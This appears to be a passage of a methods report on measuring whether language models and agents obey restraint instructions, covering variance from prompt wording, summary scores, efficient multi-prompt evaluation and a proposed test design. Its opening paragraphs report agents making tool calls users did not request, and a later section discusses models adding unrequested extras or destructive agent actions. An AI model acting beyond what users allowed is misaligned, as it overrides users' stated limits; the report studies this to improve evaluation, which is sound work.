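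Rewording the request had a large effect. Each request came in a precise, a moderate and a vague version, all with the same set of required tools. Agents kept almost exactly to that set for precise requests but called about 2.7 times as many tools as required for vague ones. One of the vague requests is "Give me an update on my finances", for which the benchmark allows only the balance of the checking account, though many people would expect more. When annotators reviewed 340 unneeded calls, they considered 93.3% of those for precise requests unwanted, compared with 63.9% for vague ones. The vague versions permit more calls, so some of the increase comes from a change in what the request allows, not from wording alone.

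Two of the five instructions come close to being equivalent. One tells the agent to "Only perform actions explicitly requested by the user". The other has the agent state in one sentence what the user is explicitly asking for, and then perform only those actions. Both limit the agent to what the user explicitly requested, and the extra sentence doesn't affect the score, which counts only tools. Yet agents made 0.53 unneeded calls per required tool under the direct instruction and 0.78 when they had to restate the request first. Zhang and colleagues report full results for three Qwen models, which show the same contrast. These are the unneeded calls per required tool, calculated in the same way:

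| Instruction | Qwen3.6-Flash | Qwen3.6-Plus | Qwen3.7-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Only explicitly requested actions | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| State the request, then do only that | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Minimum data necessary | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Restating the request made almost no difference for these models, while the direct instruction helped all of them. The minimum-data instruction helped further, by nearly the same amount. The two instructions probably set different limits, because "necessary" and "explicitly requested" can cover different data. For example, an agent may need to look up an account number that the user never asked for. If the instructions were equivalent, the choice between them would matter about as much as the decision to state a limit at all, but nobody checked whether people read them as setting the same limit.

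Restating the request may fail because the agent can describe it too broadly and then act on its own description. Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues fits this explanation. On the moderate and vague requests, asking four models to justify each planned call raised the number of tools called per required tool from 2.28 to 2.42, while asking them to filter out unjustified calls lowered it to 1.74.

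The direct instruction also contains a line that the restating one lacks: "Do not perform additional actions, even if they might be helpful." This line doesn't change what is allowed, but it explicitly mentions the habit that the instruction is meant to prevent. Running the instruction with and without the line would be a simple test of wording for agents, since the tools, requests and scoring already exist.

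## What a single-prompt restraint evaluation can support

Testing a single prompt is enough when the wording of the instruction won't change. For example, suppose a company's product always ends its prompts with "Reply with the number only". If the company tests that sentence on 500 requests like the ones its customers send, and 94% of the replies comply, it has a good estimate of how often replies will comply in use. A single prompt can also show that a model sometimes breaks a limit, because one clear failure is enough to prove it.

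Published conclusions usually extend beyond the one prompt tested. "Model A follows restraint instructions 94% of the time" also covers wordings that nobody tested, so its margin of error should allow for differences between wordings. Evaluators rarely include these differences. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Solomon Messing surveyed ten benchmarks and found none that included an estimate of how much of its error came from the prompt.

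### How wording adds to the error

Take an evaluator who draws *W* wordings at random from a pool of equivalent ones, writes *I* requests, and collects *R* replies to every combination. Each score is 1 or 0, and it splits into five parts:

$$y_{wir} = \mu + a_w + b_i + c_{wi} + e_{wir}$$

Here *μ* is the compliance rate over the whole pool of wordings and requests, *a* is how far one wording lies above or below it, *b* is the same for one request, *c* is the effect of a particular pairing of wording and request, and *e* is chance. If these parts vary independently, the variance of the average score is

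$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar y) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{W} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{I} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}\times\text{item}}}{W I} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}{W I R}$$

- The wording variance is large if models obey some wordings more often than others across all requests.
- The item variance, as before, comes from differences between requests.
- The wording-by-item variance is large if a wording works well on some requests and badly on others.
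- The residual variance, also as before, comes from differences between repeated replies to an identical prompt.

Adding requests shrinks every term except the one for wording. If "Reply with the number only" scores 10 points above the average wording, it has that advantage on 100 requests and keeps it on 10,000. A bigger test measures the score of that one sentence more precisely, but the score stays just as far from the average over all wordings. Only more wordings can reduce that error. (If the conclusion covers only the wording tested, as it did for the company above, the wording term drops out.)

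This is a simplified form of Messing's formula, which also has terms for temperature and for the choice of judge.

In the first word-count experiment by Zhan and colleagues, compliance rates for the six wordings ranged from 28.9% to 50.1%, with a mean of 42.5% and a standard deviation of about 8.1 points. An evaluator who picked one of these wordings at random would therefore have a standard error of about 8 points from wording alone. Averaging over six wordings would cut this error to 8.1/√6, or about 3.3 points.

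These numbers are only illustrative. Zhan and colleagues chose the six sentences to differ in structure, so they probably vary more than six from ordinary users would. The rates also pool eleven models that reacted very differently. On the four wordings for which this report gives each model's results, the standard deviation was 13.4 points for GPT-4o mini and 1.8 points for Claude Opus 4.8. Six is also such a small sample that, even if the wordings had been drawn at random from a bell-shaped distribution, a sample standard deviation of 8.1 would be compatible with a true one anywhere from 5 to 20.

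To compare designs, suppose the wording variance is 0.0065 (the square of 8.1 points), the item variance is 0.10, the wording-by-item variance is 0.05 and the residual variance is 0.088. The last three values are invented, but the four add to 0.244, the variance of any yes-or-no score that averages 42.5%.

| Design | Replies | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| One wording, 100 requests | 100 | 9.4 |
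| One wording, 100 requests, six repeats | 600 | 9.0 |
| One wording, 600 requests | 600 | 8.3 |
| Six wordings, the same 100 requests for each | 600 | 4.8 |
| Six wordings, a different 100 requests for each | 600 | 3.9 |

Using 500 extra replies to test new wordings halves the error, while using them for repeats or new requests barely reduces it. The design in the last row gives the most precise average, but it can't show whether the same request succeeds under every wording, and its comparisons between wordings are less precise.

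An evaluator who used one wording and 600 requests, and ignored the wording term, would report a standard error of 2.0 points when the real one is 8.3. As the number of requests grows, the reported interval keeps narrowing around the score for that one wording and becomes less likely to contain the average over all wordings. Messing showed this with votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' replies. Three language-model judges evaluated 4,676 of these comparisons using five prompts. Intervals calculated from a single judge and prompt, with 2,000 comparisons each, contained the overall average 78% of the time instead of the intended 95%.

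### How large the wording term is elsewhere

Other studies suggest that the size of the wording term depends heavily on what is being measured. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Messing found accuracy between 83.9% and 85.3% under four prompts. The prompt-related terms together made up only 2.7% of the variance of the score averaged over those prompts. With one prompt, the share would have been nearer 10%, which is still modest.

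A fifth prompt in the same study left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies ran on until the software cut them off. Messing excluded this prompt because he required variants to share an answer format. If he had kept it and marked the unfinished replies wrong, the prompt-related share would have been 70%. So one prompt that omits a format instruction can dominate an estimate of the effect of wording, which is a good reason to check first that the prompts are equivalent.

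How much the prompt matters also depends on the task. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, the choice of prompt accounted for 36% of the variance in how original the models' ideas were, but only 4% of the variance in how many ideas they produced. Repeated sampling accounted for 11% of the variance in originality and 34% of the variance in the number of ideas.

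Some published variance figures also combine components that a longer test would affect differently. *Brittlebench* (2026) divides the variance in correctness into item difficulty, prompt sensitivity and variation between runs. Because each item gets its own set of altered prompts, the prompt component contains both the wording variance and the wording-by-item variance. Adding items would average out the wording-by-item variance but not the wording variance. To find out whether a longer test would help, an evaluator therefore needs to use the same wordings for every item.

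None of these studies measured restraint, so an evaluator can't apply their percentages to it. Messing recommends running a small pilot that crosses all the factors, then a main test with the budget allocated to where the pilot found the most variance. On MMLU, this design had roughly half the error of a single-prompt test at the larger budgets, because a single-prompt test stops improving once it has used every question.

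### Choosing a summary score

After testing *W* equivalent wordings, an evaluator can summarise their compliance rates *C*<sub>w</sub> in several ways. Zhan and colleagues use three:

$$C_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{W}\sum_w C_w, \qquad C_{\text{worst}} = \min_w C_w, \qquad G = \max_w C_w - \min_w C_w$$

For the six word-count rates, the mean score is 42.5%, the worst-wording score is 28.9% and the wording gap is 21.2 points.

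Reliable@k works at the level of single requests. It is the share of requests on which the model complies under all *k* variants of the prompt:

$$\text{reliable@}k = \frac{1}{I}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\prod_{w=1}^{k} V(y_{iw})$$

Compliance rates for each wording don't determine reliable@5, the share of requests on which the model complies under all five wordings. Suppose a model complies 90% of the time under each wording. If the failures are independent, reliable@5 is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If they always fall on the same requests, reliable@5 is 90%. If no request fails under more than one wording, it is 50%. As with IFEval++, chance alone can produce a low value, so the evaluator should compare it with how often five replies to one wording all comply.

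Each measure suits a different purpose:

| What someone wants to know | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| How often the model complies for users who phrase the limit in their own way | Mean score, over wordings that users actually write |
| How often it complies in a product with one fixed instruction | Compliance rate under that instruction |
| How badly an unlucky choice of wording could turn out | Worst-wording score |
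| Whether a given request is safe however the user phrases the limit | Reliable@k |
| Whether a single-prompt score can stand for other wordings | Wording gap |

The wording gap shouldn't be used to measure quality, because a model that always ignores restraint instructions has a gap of zero. The two Claude models had a gap of zero in the JSON test because they failed under every wording.

The worst-wording score depends on the list of wordings, since adding a wording can lower the score but never raise it. For example, including "Use no word count except N" lowers the pooled worst score for word counts from 28.9% to 18.7%. Two models' worst-wording scores are comparable only if they come from the same list, and even then the result may depend on a sentence that no user would write.

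Chance also tends to lower the worst score and widen the gap between the best and worst wordings. If six wordings all have a true compliance rate of 50% and each gets 100 replies, the observed rates will have a standard deviation of 5 points. On average, the gap will be about 13 points and the worst score will be about 6 points too low. With the 3,300 replies per wording that Zhan and colleagues collected, chance would typically produce a gap of about 2 points.

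The same problem affects anyone who tries several wordings and keeps the best. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) reports that the top-ranked prompt often differs between evaluation conditions, especially when the evaluation budget is small. It recommends choosing by a lower confidence bound, which penalises prompts with uncertain scores. For example, a wording that the model followed in 46 of 50 replies (92%) has a lower bound of about 84%, while one that it followed in 450 of 500 (90%) has a lower bound of about 87% and would be the safer choice. The company should then test the chosen wording again on new requests, because its winning score is probably partly luck.

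*Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) argues that comparing models with one shared prompt can be misleading. Companies usually tune the prompt to the model they use, and the models' ranks changed when the researchers tuned a prompt for each model. This is a fair point about applications, but for restraint, a tuned prompt measures whether a skilled developer can get a model to hold back, rather than whether it does so when an ordinary user types "just the number please". If the tuning also adds solved examples, as it did in some of these experiments, the prompt also shows the model what a bare answer looks like.

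### Estimating scores over many wordings

Testing every request under 100 wordings costs 100 times as much as testing it under one. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, introduced a method called PromptEval that avoids most of this cost. It tests a small sample of the combinations and predicts the others from a statistical model borrowed from educational testing. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct answer to request *i* under wording *w* is

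$$P(y_{wi} = 1) = \sigma(\theta_w - \beta_i)$$

where *θ* is how helpful the wording is, *β* is how hard the request is, and *σ* is the same S-shaped function as in Rana's formula for forbidden words. Every reply adds information about one wording and one request, so the method can estimate a wording's overall score after trying it on only a few requests. More elaborate versions also use features of the prompt's text to predict *θ*.

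Maia Polo and colleagues tested PromptEval on three benchmarks for which they had complete results, with between 100 and 259 prompts per task. It accurately estimated the median score across all prompts from 200 evaluations per task, about 1% of the possible combinations. Extreme values, such as the score that 95% of prompts exceed, required more evaluations. They estimated that the method requires two to four times as much evaluation overall as testing a single prompt.

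The extreme scores are harder to estimate and probably more important for restraint. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest reading the 95th percentile as the score an expert prompter could reach and the 5th percentile as the score an inexperienced user might get. The 5th percentile is also steadier than the worst score, because a single odd sentence can't determine it.

PromptEval is difficult to apply to restraint because its formula gives each wording a single level of helpfulness that applies to every request. One wording might stop caveats while another stops offers of help, and which one ranks higher would then depend on which kind of extra a request tends to produce. The method might still estimate average scores well, but it would be a poor guide to reliable@k. It also needs a pool of prompts, and nobody has published a pool of 100 restraint instructions that people have checked for equivalence.

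*ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, Findings of EMNLP 2025) offers a way to estimate how many prompt variants an evaluator needs. The evaluator first chooses a tolerance, for which the paper suggests 1 point with 90% confidence, and then runs one reference model on the benchmark under 100 random variants. The method repeatedly draws smaller sets from those 100 and finds the smallest size at which a set's average almost always falls within the tolerance of the full average. The other models need only that many variants.

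Lior and colleagues tried this on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and three question-answering benchmarks. The number of variants needed differed by model and benchmark. The number for Llama 3.1 8B was a safe upper limit for the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, so a cheap model may be enough for the preliminary work. The 70B model, used as the reference, cost $420 to run, and the other four cost $60 to $100 each.

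A tolerance of 1 point is probably out of reach for restraint. If wordings have a standard deviation of 8.1 points, an average over *n* of them falls within *t* points of the true average 90% of the time when

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645 \times 8.1}{t}\right)^2$$

That gives nearly 180 wordings for a tolerance of 1 point, about 20 for 3 points and about 7 for 5 points. ReliableEval would give too low a number because it treats the average over its 100 variants as the true average, and a set of 80 or 90 drawn from those 100 will necessarily have an average close to that. With a standard deviation of 8.1 points, its procedure would stop at about 70 wordings.

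Two methods from 2026 make evaluation more efficient in other ways. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) uses past results from other models to choose the most informative questions, and matches the precision of random selection with as little as a fifth of the queries. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) divides a fixed budget between new tasks and repeated runs of the same task. Both methods would narrow the interval around one wording's score without reducing the uncertainty due to the choice of wording. They could still be useful if the evaluator used the saved queries to test more wordings.

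The simple approach of running every wording on every request is usually affordable for a restraint test. Six wordings, 100 requests and three repeats make 1,800 replies per model, and most of them should be short.

### Why rankings survive some rewordings

If an evaluator only wants to know which model is better, a wording that lowers scores matters little as long as it lowers every model's score by about the same amount. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of this kind, is encouraging. It used GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, then tested 34 models on them.

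Most models scored lower on the paraphrases. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 did, while five stayed about the same and one improved. Depending on the benchmark, a typical model gave more than one answer to between 15% and 30% of questions across the six versions. Yet the rankings hardly changed. Kendall's τ, a measure of rank correlation, stayed above 0.9 on every benchmark, which means that, ignoring ties, fewer than 5% of pairs of models swapped places.

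Zhan and colleagues found much less stability. When they compared their other wordings with the plain positive sentence, τ ranged from 0.51 to 0.84, and up to 24.1% of pairs reversed.

The studies differ in several ways that help explain this, most importantly in what the researchers reworded. Lunardi and colleagues paraphrased the questions, and each simulated test used a randomly chosen version of every question. A model might do badly on one paraphrase and well on the next, but over thousands of questions these effects average out. In the variance formula, these wording effects belong to single items, so adding items shrinks them. Zhan and colleagues attached the same sentence to all 100 requests, so a model that handled that sentence badly did worse on every request. A benchmark with a single restraint instruction has the same weakness.

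The spread between models matters too. The 34 models' average accuracy ranged from 24%, which is close to guessing, to 87%. Rewording is unlikely to push a model from one end of that range to the other. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, shows what happens when models are closer together. For a typical one of its 15 models, changing the prompt moved the overall score by only 14% of the distance between the best and worst models. Some models nevertheless moved by up to seven places, because those in the middle were so tightly packed. (The prompts ranged from generic to specific, so they weren't equivalent.)

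Maia Polo and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B ranked first among 15 models under every template when scores were averaged over the whole MMLU benchmark. Within individual subjects, however, the gap between the best and worst templates averaged around 10 points for most models. A restraint test with one type of request is more like a single subject than the whole benchmark.

Lunardi and colleagues included a restraint instruction in their prompt but didn't measure whether the models obeyed it. Every question came with "Please respond with just the number, without any additional text, symbols, or punctuation", and they took the model's most probable first token as its answer. A model that would have gone on to explain itself therefore scored the same as one that would have stopped. They never systematically reworded the instruction, and although they say that rephrasing the prompt made no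 difference to the answers, they report no data on this.

They suspect that scores were lower on the paraphrases because models had seen the original questions in training. That is plausible, but the paraphrases may also have been slightly harder or less accurate, and the paper's main check can't rule this out. They counted how many different answers a model gave as more paraphrases were added, and took the steady rise as a sign that the paraphrases kept their meaning. But that count can only stay the same or rise, however good or bad the paraphrases are.

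Evaluators can thus reasonably expect stable rankings when models differ widely and the wording varies from item to item. They have little reason to expect that two models a few points apart under one fixed restraint instruction would keep their order under another wording. A standard error calculated from the requests alone doesn't include the uncertainty from wording. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, acknowledges that its intervals cover only the choice of its 225 test items and that it did not vary the prompts.

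### From broken limits to a claim of overreach

People often want to conclude something about the model itself, for example that it "overreaches". This can mean that its outputs contained extras in a particular test, which a single-prompt evaluation can establish. It can also mean that the model tends to do more than users allow, even when they have made the limit clear. A compliance rate alone doesn't establish this tendency, because a model can break a restraint instruction for other reasons.

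A model may fail because it said too little, as in most of the failures under the positive word-count sentence. It may be unable to do the task, as when it miscounts its own words. The checker may reject an answer over something trivial, such as a full stop or a code fence. Or the model may have misread the instruction, as some models apparently did when they left out a keyword because "avoid" appeared near it.

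A failure under one wording can't show whether the model misread that sentence or generally tends to add things, but testing more wordings can. Suppose a model that merely misread one sentence would disobey an equivalent one 20% of the time, and a model with a strong habit of adding extras would disobey it 80% of the time. Each further failure then multiplies the odds of habit over misreading by four, so five further failures multiply them by about 1,000.

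That calculation assumes the wordings fail independently. If all five begin with "Avoid", one misunderstanding could explain every failure, so five failures would be hardly better evidence than one. The wordings should therefore differ in structure as well as vocabulary, and include both positive and negative instructions of varying length.

A model that fails under every wording may follow instructions poorly in general. An evaluator can test this with a constraint that goes against the model's habits without limiting what it may add. For the leap-year question, "Write the number in words" would work, since models normally write "366". If a model reliably writes "three hundred and sixty-six" but then offers a list of leap years, despite an instruction to give only the number, it has a problem with restraint in particular. For a coding agent, an evaluator could pair "touch no other file"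 with a rule about how to name new files.

The evaluator could also check whether the model can recognise a violation, by showing it the instruction and the reply "366. Would you like a list of the next few leap years?" and asking whether the reply obeys. If the model correctly answers no but still produces such replies itself, it probably hasn't misunderstood the instruction. This isn't conclusive, because a model may interpret an instruction differently when judging a reply than when writing one.

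Even strong evidence about a model's text doesn't show how the same model behaves as an agent. Deleting the wrong folder can destroy a company's data, whereas an unwanted caveat wastes a few seconds of a reader's time, so developers may well handle the two differently in post-training. The surrounding software also affects behavior, as the contrast between Claude Code and OpenHands showed. Researchers who claim that a model overreaches as an agent should test its actions and name the software in their report.

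### A design that separates the explanations

A test of "answer only this" could combine the following parts, none of which is technically difficult.

The evaluator writes about 100 requests with short, clear answers. Some should be on topics where models tend to add a lot (health, law, money) and others on topics where they add very little, because wording probably matters most for the first kind.

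As a control, each request also goes to the model without the restraint instruction. If only 5% of those replies contain extras, a 95% compliance rate with the instruction is no improvement.

Five or six wordings of the instruction are a practical minimum. People should first check that the wordings are equivalent, and the evaluator should fix the list before seeing any results. Wordings collected from real users would give a more meaningful average score than wordings invented for the test.

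The evaluator tests each wording in three positions: in the system prompt, before the question, and after the question. If they test different wordings only at the end of the prompt, and different positions with only one wording, they can't tell whether a wording that works well in one position fails in another.

A matched formatting constraint, "Write the number in words," should appear in the same positions as the restraint instruction, with the same number of wordings and sentences of similar length.

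Three replies to each prompt are enough to estimate the residual variance. The evaluator should run all the conditions in random order over the same period to guard against drift.

With five wordings, the full design has 15 restraint conditions, 15 formatting conditions and one control. At 100 requests and three repeats, it needs 9,300 replies per model. A smaller version rotates the placements, so that each request is paired with every wording in only one of the three positions. This version needs 3,300 replies per model, and each combination of wording and placement still gets about 100 of them. A pilot with 20 requests would show whether extra replies in the main test should go to more wordings, requests or repeats.

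A strict checker that ignores formatting marks can do most of the scoring, and the results should list each kind of extra content separately. The evaluator should publish each wording's text and rate, with an uncertainty interval, because readers can't recover the individual rates from a summary.

The three sets of results (with no limit, with the restraint wordings and with the formatting constraint) then support different conclusions:

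| Extras with no limit | Restraint wordings | Formatting constraint | Most reasonable reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Obeyed under all | Obeyed | The model holds back when told to |
| Common | Broken under one or two | Obeyed | The model handles those sentences badly |
| Common | Broken under all | Obeyed | The model tends to exceed limits on its answers |
| Common | Broken under all | Broken | The model follows instructions poorly in general |
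| Rare | Obeyed under all | Obeyed | The requests were too easy to test restraint |
| Rare | Broken under some | Obeyed | Those wordings may themselves prompt extras |

Real results will usually be rates such as 60% or 85% rather than the table's "obeyed" and "broken", so the evaluator can compare the differences between rates. If restraint wordings are obeyed 60% of the time on average and formatting wordings 90%, and the 30-point difference appears under nearly every pair of wordings, the third row is the closest match. If the difference comes from two bad sentences, the closest match is the second row.

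An evaluator who can test only one prompt would fill one cell of this design, and could still report the result accurately: "With the instruction 'Reply with the number only' placed after the question, 94% of 500 replies contained nothing else." The easiest improvement would be to add the control, which needs no new wordings and shows how much difference the instruction made. The next would be to add a second and third wording, which would give the first indication of whether the 94% reflects the model's general behavior or this particular wording.
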